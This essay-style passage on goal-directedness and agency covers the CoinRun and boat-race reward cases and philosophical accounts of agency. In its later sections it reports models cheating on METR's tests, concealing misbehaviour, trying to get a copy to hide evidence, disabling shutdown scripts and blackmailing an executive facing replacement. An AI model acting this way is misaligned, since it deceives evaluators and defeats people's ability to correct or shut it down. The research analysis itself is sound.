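Google DeepMind (2020) treats the boat race as a problem with shaping rewards. Engineers use these to reward steps towards a goal, since a program that gets no reward before the finish may never reach it by chance. But shaping rewards can change which policy is best. One way to avoid this is to give every position a value and reward the program only for the change in value when it moves. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, a circling boat would then lose on one stretch whatever it gained on another. CoastRunners gave points each time the boat hit a target, even one it had hit before, so circling could keep earning points.

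The boat race fits the evaluator claim well. The program did what its reward favoured, and the mistake was OpenAI's. The game's makers decided what earned points, and the researchers decided to train the program on those points, so people set both the standard it met and the one it failed.

CoinRun is a harder case because the reward was right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained programs on this simple video game, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It missed the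 coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may still have had some influence.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to use them for a different goal. Unlike the boat, which scored highly on a reward that did not match what its designers wanted, the CoinRun program scored badly on a reward that did match.

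The same researchers built a maze with keys and chests, in which each chest took one key to open and only opening chests earned points. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In the test the ratio was reversed, but the program still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed what it was already carrying.

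| System | What the designers wanted | What the reward measured | What the system pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | A fast finish | Targets hit | Targets in the lagoon |
| CoinRun | The coin | The coin | The right-hand end of the level |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Chests opened | Keys |

In the original CoinRun training levels, "go right" and "get the coin" always led to the same place, so both earned the same reward. The error was easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues found that the program did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the error and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the program to reach it anywhere in a level. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a method that corrected the error without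 new information about rewards.

### A goal of its own, or only an error?

Nobody wanted the CoinRun program to run past the coin, and it was never rewarded for doing so. This refutes the simplest form of the evaluator claim, that the goals a system appears to have are people's goals. But a goal that nobody assigned may belong to no one, rather than to the system. For example, nobody wants a shopping trolley with a bad wheel to veer left, but veering left is not the trolley's goal either.

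The program is more flexible than the trolley, since it reached the end of levels it had never encountered before. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to make this difference exact. Given a path τ that a system has taken, they compare two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R
p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a fixed rule for moving that has no goal, and η is the probability the researcher assigns to each goal or device in advance. If p_agt is larger, the path looks goal-directed. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of more than 0.99 that a program was goal-directed when it reliably went to where its goal used to be, and about 0.07 for a program that got stuck when its starting point changed.

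So a system can, in a clear sense, pursue a goal that its designers did not choose. However, the test measures how well describing the system as having goals fits its path, and the researcher has to supply the list of possible goals. A heat-seeking missile would presumably pass too. The test does not address whether anything is better or worse for the system itself.

Another CoinRun experiment makes it harder to say what the system's own goal would be. The program had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated how much reward would follow. Training used the estimates to improve the choices. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The character ran through it without stopping all 114 times it got there, although the estimates were highest just before the wall. One part had apparently learned to go right, and the other to assign high value to being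 at the wall. People have conflicting aims too, but a person can lose something by acting on the wrong one.

Whether such a program has made an error depends on what its designers meant it to do. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a program to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time by their count. That was a mistake if the designers meant it to seek lines but a success if they meant it to seek yellow things, and the training had not settled which. The evaluator claim is right about errors of this sort. But showing that the gem was the program's own goal would require an outcome that was bad for the program whatever the designers meant. Missing the gem does not seem to be one, because the program did not learn during the test and so neither object made any lasting difference to it.

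### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

The gap between what people want and what a score measures also affects tests of commercial AI models. In June 2026 METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates such models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It got three very different estimates from the same set of attempts.

METR's measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. People first do a range of tasks so that METR knows how long each takes them, and then the model attempts the same tasks. As Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rates and finds the length of task at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. In a simple form, the curve is

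P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1 and h were 11.3 hours, the model would complete about 92 per cent of one-hour tasks and 22 per cent of forty-hour tasks. The horizon is a measure of difficulty and not of how long the model can keep running, a distinction that eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* emphasizes.

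GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests (*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, the model made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

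| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper limit rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

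The estimate changed more than twentyfold because people counted the same attempts in three different ways. People decide what counts as success, so the evaluator claim is correct to that extent. But their decision does not change what the model can do, which is why METR could use other evidence to judge the figures.

The result also leaves open whether the model had a standard apart from METR's. METR wanted solutions within the rules, while the automatic scoring measured whether the submitted work passed. The cheating fits the scoring better than it fits what METR wanted. METR also reports that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour and reasoned a good deal about the test environment. OpenAI described incidents to METR in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. This behaviour depends on what the evaluators would find out, so the model was not merely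 carrying out their wishes. But passing the tests may still have been a leftover of training, like running right in CoinRun. METR cautions that prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its summary before publication. METR says that their review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. It advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

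Automatic scoring at least makes clear what the score measures. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) observes that people in real workplaces may disagree about whether a finished task was done well. METR has since added tasks that call for more judgement, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of them, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The only score for this task is the judges' opinion. The same is true of most essays and buildings, and nobody concludes that writers and architects have no goals. Dependence on human judges comes from the kind of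 work, so it doesn't distinguish machines from people.

### Butlin's case for minimal agency

In a 2022 paper, Patrick Butlin, then a philosopher at Oxford, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents in a minimal sense. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour is action if a system has learned to produce it in response to an internal state because that state correlates with some feature of the world. A bird that has learned to peck at red pellets acts in this sense. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are around, and learning has connected that state to pecking because the pellets were good to eat.

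Butlin thinks this is too broad. AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels photographs, also learned to respond to internal states that correlate with features of its input, such as pandas. But it only labels images and does not seem to be pursuing anything. It learned by supervised learning, in which the training data supply the correct answer for each input, and its answers do not affect which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, nobody tells the program the correct action, and each action affects which state comes next. The program therefore has to learn to reach states from which it can get more reward later, as when it crosses the bridge to get to the melon.

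On Butlin's account, a system is an agent if and only if it came to produce its outputs through a process that includes learning, is sensitive to what those outputs lead to, and works to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes. A program that learned to play Atari video games by Q-learning qualifies, even after engineers switch off its learning, because its past learning still explains what it does.

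Some reinforcement learners also build a model of their environment and search ahead in it before they act. In the melon game, such a program would store that the bridge leads to the far side and that a melon there earns 10 points, and could then work out that crossing is worth 9. If it learned that the melon had gone, it could stop crossing at once, whereas a simple Q-learner might need several unrewarded trips before its estimate fell far enough. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that what these model-based systems do may reasonably be called action for reasons. Their behaviour is closer to what philosophers call intentional action than anything a bacterium does.

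Butlin explains where the goals come from by analogy with biology. On a mainstream view, the function of a heart is to pump blood because hearts that did so helped their owners to reproduce, and that is why hearts exist now. Similarly, dispositions last through training if they lead to more reward. He grants that something can persist because of its effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it, but leaking is not the hose's function. To have a goal and not just a function, a system must also use information about what its actions lead to, in a way that tends to increase its reward.

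If this is right, the boat in the lagoon succeeded by its own standard as well as by the score. It is harder to say whether the CoinRun program succeeded. Training preserved its dispositions because they led to coins, so on Butlin's account its goal was presumably still to earn reward. By that standard, it failed when it ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues would say that its goal had become reaching the end of the level. The two descriptions differ on whether a system's goal is what training selected for or what the system now appears to seek.

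Butlin's emphasis on history has another odd consequence. Engineers could use supervised learning to train a second program to copy everything the Atari player does. The copy would respond to every situation as the original does, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because its own training was not sensitive to what its outputs led to. This resembles the difficulty with requiring a cell to have living ancestors. Butlin accepts the consequence because he thinks that whether an output is an action depends on how it came about.

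### What a low score costs the learner

Organicists can accept everything Butlin says about learning and still deny that the program is an agent, arguing that nothing is at stake for it. For much the same reason, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde exclude systems that only optimize a function fixed from outside. Butlin sets their approach aside as too focused on biology, but they do not require an agent to be alive, so even a functionalist must answer their objection.

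The most promising answer is that a low reward does affect the learner. It changes the numbers that determine what the program will do, so a disposition that scores badly may disappear. But the program does not need that disposition to keep running, and may well play better without it. The processor works just as well after a thousand games without a point. A starving bacterium, by contrast, loses the enzymes it needs to make more enzymes.

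Engineers could add a rule that deletes any program whose score falls too low. The learner's existence would then depend on its score, but only because of the added rule, so organicists and functionalists would disagree about it as they do about the simulated cell's need for repair. Reinforcement learning does not settle that disagreement, but it shows that a system can learn, plan ahead and pursue an unintended goal even when its existence does not depend on how well it performs. The two sides differ over whether those abilities are enough for genuine agency.

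### Natural selection set human goals too

If a goal has to come from within to count, human goals may not count either, because natural selection shaped them. Langosco and colleagues draw this parallel. Evolution optimizes for genetic fitness, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. For most of human history, enjoying food and sex went along with leaving descendants, just as going right went along with reaching the coin. By the standard of selection, someone who uses contraception fails in the same way as the agent that runs past the coin. Hardly anyone would infer that this person has no goals, so a goal can evidently be one's own even if it is the unintended result of an outside process.

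One reply is that natural selection, unlike CoinRun's designers, does not want anything. It is only the fact that some variants leave more descendants than others, so there is no evaluator to whom human goals could really belong. This difference is real, but it shows only that human goals do not belong to selection, without explaining what makes them ours.

A better organicist reply is that an organism's norms depend on how it is organized now. History explains how a bacterium came to need sugar, but it needs sugar now because its enzymes are wearing out. The same distinction applies to animals that learn from rewards. Butlin notes that psychologists and neuroscientists widely regard humans and other animals as reinforcement learners, so learning from rewards cannot be what sets them apart from machines. But an animal has needs that its rewards can fail to serve. An animal that fills up on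 something sweet with no calories is rewarded but still starving, much like a bacterium that climbs towards a chemical it cannot use. By contrast, if the designers of CoinRun lost interest in coins, the program's reward would no longer have any purpose it could fail to serve.

This reply works for hunger but is less convincing for love or music. People care about many things that do little to keep them alive, and a violinist may ruin her health by practising. An organicist could say that such goals belong to her because they have become part of a way of life that sustains itself, as Barandiaran and colleagues suggest for habits. This is plausible, but it gives up the direct link between a goal and the body's needs, and it raises the question of whether a machine could have self-sustaining habits too. Alternatively, the organicist could say that any goal counts as one's own if a living body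 learned it. They would then have to explain why this holds even when the goal harms that body. Present organization therefore gives a good account of why some, but not yet all, of our goals are our own.

### Does agency depend on the frame?

All these arguments assume that there is a fact about whether a system has goals of its own. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that there is no such fact until someone has chosen a frame of reference. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they start from the same 2009 definition as Soto and Sonnenschein, which they divide into four properties. They claim that each one depends on a choice:

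- Individuality depends on where one draws the boundary. A stick may count as part of the person who is using it or as part of the surroundings.
- Being the source of an action depends on which variables one includes in a causal model. With one set the model contains an agent, and with another it does not.
- Having a goal depends on which goals one counts as meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.
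- Adapting depends on which changes in behaviour one counts. A program that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does.

The argument about goals rests on a mathematical point about inferring what reward a system is maximizing from its behaviour. A reward function that gives 0 for everything fits any behaviour, because every policy then has the same return and is therefore optimal. To rule it out, researchers need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or for explanations that help predict what the system will do.

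But experiments can narrow the choice. Both "go right" and "go to the wall" fitted the character's behaviour in CoinRun until the researchers made the wall permeable, after which only "go right" did. Abel and colleagues accept that behaviour fails to determine the reward only without such interventions. They also say their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof.

Their argument also applies to bacteria, which they do not discuss. A biologist could draw the boundary of *E. coli* at its membrane, or include the thin layer of water that it stirs up. The cell's movements are equally consistent with the goal of finding food and the goal of turning its motors. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly admitted that a modeller's choices partly determine where agency appears. If the choice of frame really were arbitrary, people would be ascribing goals to bacteria just as they do to machines, and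 Soto and Sonnenschein could no longer say that a bacterium has goals while a machine is merely ascribed them.

But Abel and colleagues confuse dependence on a word's meaning with dependence on an observer. Whether a whale is a fish depends on what "fish" means, and people once used the word more broadly than biologists do now. Once the meaning is fixed, the whale's anatomy settles the matter. Similarly, someone has to decide that "goal" will mean a condition that a system must meet to keep existing. After that, no observer decides whether *E. coli* needs sugar, since the cell will decay without it however anyone draws the boundary. A rock can stop halfway down a hill and still keep existing. The bacterium therefore has a goal under this definition and the rock doesn't, and nobody has to adjust the frame to get that result.

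This does not vindicate the definition itself. Butlin defines "goal" by a history of learning, so the Atari player has goals but the bacterium may not, since an individual cell's methyl groups record recent concentrations but the cell does not learn from them which actions are rewarded. Abel and colleagues are right that a description of inputs and outputs alone cannot decide between this meaning and the organicist's. But they go too far in calling the choice arbitrary, and they themselves suggest that explanatory power might be a reason to prefer one frame to another. Both meanings are useful by that test, because the organicist's explains why starvation is bad for a cell even when nobody is watching it, and Butlin's explains why a program crosses a bridge that brings it no reward.

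## Language models that act through tools

The programs that learned CoinRun and the boat race could each play only the game they had learned, but a language model connected to tools can attempt almost any computer task that someone can describe in words. Companies sell such systems as "agents". Wong (2025) found that the literature offers ethical and practical reasons for treating artificial agents as agents but assumes that they can act.

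### How a language-model agent repairs a program

A language model continues a text. As Barandiaran and Almendros describe the process, the model cuts the text into tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would come next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting that controls how often unlikely tokens are drawn. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the first would have a probability of 88 per cent at T = 1 and 73 per cent at T = 2. The computer draws a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

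A separate program turns the model into an AI agent by running it in a loop. For example, a developer at an online shop might tell the agent that some orders over 100 euros are not getting the discount they should, and ask it to find out why and fix the problem.

1. The surrounding program gives the model this request and a list of tools, such as a way to search files and run commands.
2. The model writes a command that searches the shop's code for the word "discount". The surrounding program executes it and adds the result to the model's text.
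3. The model finds that the code rounds each total to whole euros before checking it, so an order of 100.40 euros counts as 100. It writes a test that reproduces the fault.
4. It changes the line and runs all the tests. One of them, which checks invoices, now fails, so it revises the change and runs them again.
5. It writes what it found in a file of notes, which the surrounding program will load next time, and stops.

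The developer supplies only the request. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that, for now, people set most of the goals of language models that act through tools, and the models are free only to choose the steps. Chai and Railton do not think agency in general has to work this way, since people and other animals also revise their final goals.

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon of roughly 11.3 hours suggests that AI agents can now do much of this work unaided, though that estimate is shaky. When Barandiaran and Almendros wrote in 2024, such systems scored far below people on tests of this kind, because mistakes accumulated when nobody was there to catch them. They imagined a system that followed a cake recipe with 98 per cent accuracy and still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. At 98 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of completing fifty steps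 without a mistake is about 36 per cent. If the system caught and repaired nine in ten of its mistakes, the chance of finishing with none left would be about 90 per cent.

### Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict

Barandiaran was first author on the 2009 definition of agency, and he and Almendros apply its three conditions to ChatGPT. They conclude that ChatGPT does not meet the conditions of individuality and normativity and only partly meets that of interactional asymmetry.

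An individual has to produce itself, or at least sustain itself, but people build, store and run a language model, and nothing it writes after training changes it. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the text passing through the model, or the fixed series of operations that transforms the text. The hardware would work just as well if it were running something else or nothing at all.

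The AI agent's notes weaken one of these grounds, because a system that loads last week's notes is affected by what it did last week, even if its model has not changed. But the notes make it no easier to identify the individual. A thousand developers may be using the same model at once, each with separate notes, and any of them could use their notes with a different model. The model and notes together are a better candidate for the individual than either alone, but they are combined only by another program, and neither makes or repairs the other.

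Barandiaran and Almendros give several reasons for denying that ChatGPT has normativity. It is not at risk of falling apart if it does nothing. People set its goals, both through their requests and through the error measure that its training reduced. It also does not recognize its own failures unless someone asks it to look for them.

The last of these grounds is now outdated, because the AI agent in the example runs the tests, finds that one fails and revises its work without anyone pointing out the mistake. The ground was weak even in 2024, since Adler's bacteria did not notice their mistakes either. Noticing mistakes also does not make the AI agent a genuine agent, because it checks its work against a standard that the developer supplied.

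The other grounds do not depend on how well the system performs. If the repair fails, the shop loses money, but the AI agent loses nothing that it needs. Barandiaran and Almendros, who call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", explain why the agent's work still looks purposeful. People with purposes wrote the texts the model learned from, so what it writes has the structure of purposeful work, and further training on human ratings keeps its writing within limits that people find acceptable.

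Their verdict on asymmetry was only partial, and it has weakened more than the others. They argue that ChatGPT merely reacts. It stores nothing of its own between one token and the next, so if someone asks it to think of a number and keep it secret, it has nowhere to keep the number. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. But they already granted in 2024 that tools and memory make the system less purely reactive, because it then rewrites some of the text that will drive it later.

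Over hours of work, the balance of the interaction shifts much further toward the AI agent. The agent can write the secret number in a file. By its two-hundredth command, nearly everything the model responds to results from its own earlier commands. If it installs a missing piece of software, it changes what all its later commands can do, and the 2009 definition requires this kind of change to the terms of an interaction. The agent still needs a request to begin, but a firefighter also waits for an alarm before acting. On this account, it lacks a norm of its own for the activity to serve, so the case against its agency now rests almost entirely on the other two conditions.

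### Agency grounded in habits

Those conditions do not require metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros hold that mental life, or a life of sensing and moving, can also ground agency, because habits can sustain themselves much as a cell does. For example, someone who walks every morning sleeps better and so wakes early enough to walk again. Habits also support one another, and the resulting network gives a person an identity that particular actions can uphold or damage. Using themselves as an example, Barandiaran and Almendros say that a philosopher struggles to write a good paper about GPT because being a philosopher is part of his identity. A bad paper would be a failure by that standard, even though it would not make him ill.

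A system that was not alive would have to meet roughly these requirements to qualify in the same way:

- What it does must change it, so that using a pattern of behaviour strengthens the pattern and neglect weakens it.
- The patterns must depend on one another, as the constraints in a cell do, so that losing some of them endangers the rest.
- The whole network must be able to fall apart, and the system must adjust its behaviour in ways that help to prevent this.

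The AI agent that repaired the discount program does not come close. Suppose its notes include a rule to run every test after each change. It follows the rule, catches a fault and adds a note that the rule was useful. The behaviour reinforces itself in a small loop, but the note would remain in the file for years even if nobody ran the system again, and no other note depends on it.

There is also some doubt about whether notes amount to a change in the system at all. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, distinguish systems whose rule for transforming inputs is fixed from systems whose rule changes as a result of their own activity. In symbols, the output of a system with a fixed rule is

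R(t) = 𝒯[I(t)] + ε(t)

where I is the input, 𝒯 the rule and ε random error. They hold that only a system whose activity alters 𝒯 can be an agent. If the notes belong to the rule, the AI agent passes, because it will handle the same request differently next week. If they belong to the input, it fails, because the model that reads them is the same. A neuroscientist could redescribe a brain in the same way, with the strengths of its connections as inputs to fixed laws of physics. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, but their own test seems to need a choice of frame before anyone can apply it.

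Engineers could bring a system closer to meeting the requirements by letting the model itself change as it works and making unused patterns fade. But the fading would follow a rule that someone wrote, as the membrane's decay does in the simulated cell, so the organicist and the functionalist would disagree about both for the same reasons. Barandiaran and Almendros do not clearly take either side. They write that individuality and normativity emerge from the "deep materiality" of natural agents, and that systems built like today's language models might never meet some strong requirements, such as having a living body. But they see no reason to rule out new forms of digital agency, and say that the organization of a system's processes is what ultimately matters.

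Barandiaran and Almendros disagree here with Soto and Sonnenschein, who hold that agency cannot be separated from the materials of living cells. Soto and Sonnenschein would deny that a computer with a network of habits it had to maintain was an agent, whereas Barandiaran and Almendros would have to consider the possibility. The weakness of the more permissive view is that every known network of habits belongs to an animal whose metabolism keeps its brain working, so nobody knows whether habits could ground agency without a living body.

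Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that language models' lack of agency may be an intended safety feature, since a system that could create its own norms could revolt against people's orders as well as accept them.

### One repair, several verdicts

Other philosophers apply different criteria, and some of them would call the system that repaired the discount program an agent. Floridi (2023), for example, argues in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that people used to assume that acting intelligently required being intelligent, and that AI has separated the two. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* summarizes a lecture in which he said that AI systems solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. In 2004 he and Sanders proposed that an artificial agent must be interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other),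 autonomous (it can change its state without direct outside control) and adaptive (it adjusts its behaviour in response to earlier interactions). The AI agent meets all three criteria because it edits files and responds to test results, chooses its commands without supervision, and revises changes that did not work.

Barandiaran and Almendros reverse Floridi's description of language models. They think the models draw on the collective intelligence stored in human writing but have no agency, so "intelligence without agency" would describe them better. Both sides could watch every command in the repair, agree about what it did, and still disagree about whether the model was an agent, because only Barandiaran and Almendros require an agent to have a stake in the outcome.

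List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that an intentional agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. The AI agent appears to represent the rounding as the cause of the fault, to aim at a program that gives the right discounts, and to change the code accordingly. List thinks companies and states can be agents by the same criteria. He defends this by arguing that if scientists cannot explain how something behaves without treating it as an agent, they have a provisional reason to think it is one, just as they have reason to believe in gravity because physical explanations depend on it.

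The argument is stronger for a language model than one might expect. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that a person working 40 hours a week would need about 500 million years to do by hand the arithmetic GPT-3 performs to process a 2,000-token text. Nobody could explain the repair at that level, while "it ran the invoice test because it suspected that its change had broken something" explains a step at once. According to List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the success of such an explanation can be evidence of agency without being what agency consists in, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. This offers a reply to the objection that the estimate shows only how slowly people calculate.

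The evidence is also open to challenge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a theory that a model's words can refer to things because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and the world. The overview points out that even if this theory is right, the model may not mean anything by those words. The word "total" in the AI agent's notes might refer to the price of an order even though nothing in the system has a belief about prices. The overview finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality and forms of agency that people attribute to them.

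Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids a single verdict by rating systems on five dimensions. The AI agent does well on some and badly on others:

- Goal-directedness: it keeps working towards correct discounts when something gets in the way, so ascribing that goal helps to predict what it will do. A pocket calculator seeks no state of affairs and has no goals in this sense. To score highly, the AI agent would also have to work out the value of possible actions from separate estimates of what they lead to and how good that is.
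- Autonomy: ChatGPT does nothing until someone writes to it, whereas animals start by themselves. The AI agent also waits for a request, but then continues for a long time without another.
- Efficacy: a language model without tools only supplies text for people to act on. With tools it can change the shop's program, but it would have to act directly on the physical world, without human help or monitoring, to score highly.
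- Planning: it reproduces the fault before trying to fix it, although reproducing a fault is useful only for what comes later.
- Intentionality: it would need beliefs and the ability to reflect on its reasons and revise them. It writes down reasons and sometimes withdraws them, but whether the written reasons are the ones that produce its behaviour is a further question.

The scheme usefully shows that tools give a model some efficacy where it had none, without changing the model itself. Dung also grants that a person can score high on some dimensions and low on others. For example, someone with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores low on efficacy and high on every other dimension.

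However, a profile does not show how people should treat a system, so van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want a threshold for agency. They argue that people rely on machines but trust agents, and treat the two quite differently. On their account, an agent's actions and goals always depend on its environment, on what it is able to do, and on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. A single-celled organism falls short because its reaction to light seems to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is. Their account therefore excludes the bacterium that Soto and Sonnenschein treat as the model of minimal agency. They did not think that the language models of 2024 were agents either, but expected that models with memory and tools might become agents. The AI agent with its notes has moved in that direction.

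Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, objects that Floridi's criteria count too many things as agents. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. When an arm fetches food, the arm and not the brain determines where it will bend, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. The arm is therefore interactive, autonomous and adaptive, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. Figà-Talamanca argues that its movement counts as fetching only because there is an animal with a mouth to bring the food to. The same movement by a severed arm would be little different from a twitch. Likewise, a self-driving car's software is driving only because someone wants to go somewhere, and the AI agent is repairing the discount program only because the shop wants correct discounts.

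The comparison is a good objection to Floridi's criteria, but this explanation of it would also count against a sailor, whose work makes full sense only as part of running a ship. Figà-Talamanca replies that an observer can see what a sailor is trying to do without knowing about the rest of the crew, which is not true of a compass. But someone who read only the AI agent's commands could easily tell that it was looking for a fault in how the program rounds totals, so by that test it resembles the sailor more than the compass.

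Figà-Talamanca has a better argument, that an agent must both generate its own goals and pursue them. In the octopus, the brain generates the goals and relies on the arms to help pursue them, so only the whole animal is an agent. The AI agent pursues a goal that the developer gave it, so on this view only the developer, or the shop as a whole, acts. List could agree that the shop is an agent, but he would add that its parts can be agents too, as its employees are.

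| Account | What it asks for | Verdict on the AI agent | What might change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and Almendros | An individual that sustains itself and has norms of its own | Not a genuine agent | Habits that it had to keep up |
| Floridi | Interaction, independence and adaptation | An agent without intelligence | Finding that it cannot adapt |
| List | Beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them | An intentional agent | Behaviour too erratic to explain by beliefs and goals |
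| Dung | Degrees of five abilities | Clear planning, limited efficacy, doubtful intentionality | Better measurements of each ability |
| Figà-Talamanca | Generating goals and pursuing them | Part of a larger system that acts | Goals that nobody gave it |

Some of these disagreements depend on facts that researchers could find out, such as whether the model's written reasons produce its behaviour. Others depend on what "agent" should mean, such as whether a goal that came from someone else can be an agent's own. Whether a model has steady goals is a factual question, but how much the answer matters depends on the definition of agency. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) counts a system as an agent to the extent that it is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals, and that the system pursues coherent goals in many different environments. Shea, in *Representation and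 Agency*, points out that any account based purely on behaviour includes a requirement of coherence. If a model's goals changed with every rewording of its instructions, accounts like List's would provide less reason to call it an agent. Neither result would change Barandiaran and Almendros's view unless the model had something to lose.

### Do models keep their goals, or themselves?

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested how long models keep a goal. Each model received an explicit goal and then faced circumstances that favoured a competing one. The best performer, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, though every model drifted to some degree. Drift increased along with the models' tendency to continue patterns in the recent text. So a model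 can hold a goal steadily for the length of a book, but the goal comes from its instructions and seems to weaken because text accumulates rather than because the model has a competing desire.

A goal that nobody assigned would be stronger evidence of agency, and self-preservation is the obvious candidate. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research had models work through a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a warning appeared that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue, in certain set-ups as often as 97 per cent of the time. Some did so even when instructed not to interfere.

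One explanation is that the models were trying to finish their task. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version of the experiment and noticed that the instruction to complete the problems conflicted with the instruction to allow the shutdown. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade's later experiments included similarly explicit instructions and some models still resisted, so ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation. But the rate of resistance varied greatly with the wording of the prompt, including how strongly it suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

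In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one version, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and also that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. The firm's plans in this version also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions, but some models still resorted to blackmail when they faced only the threat of replacement. An unfinished task therefore explains these results less well than those of the maths experiment.

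Training text may explain this behaviour better. People have written many stories in which a computer fights for its survival, and a scenario with a threat, a secret and a deadline resembles the opening of one. If a language model is a talking library, as Barandiaran and Almendros suggest, it would probably continue such an opening as those stories usually do. The experiment offers some support for this, since Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. However, the same figures fit a model that behaves better when it suspects it is being watched, so they do not show which explanation is right.

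There is less evidence from more realistic settings. AISI had found no spontaneous attempts at self-copying by December 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol did try to get another copy of itself to hide evidence, but hiding evidence can protect a result or a record of good behaviour without protecting the model.

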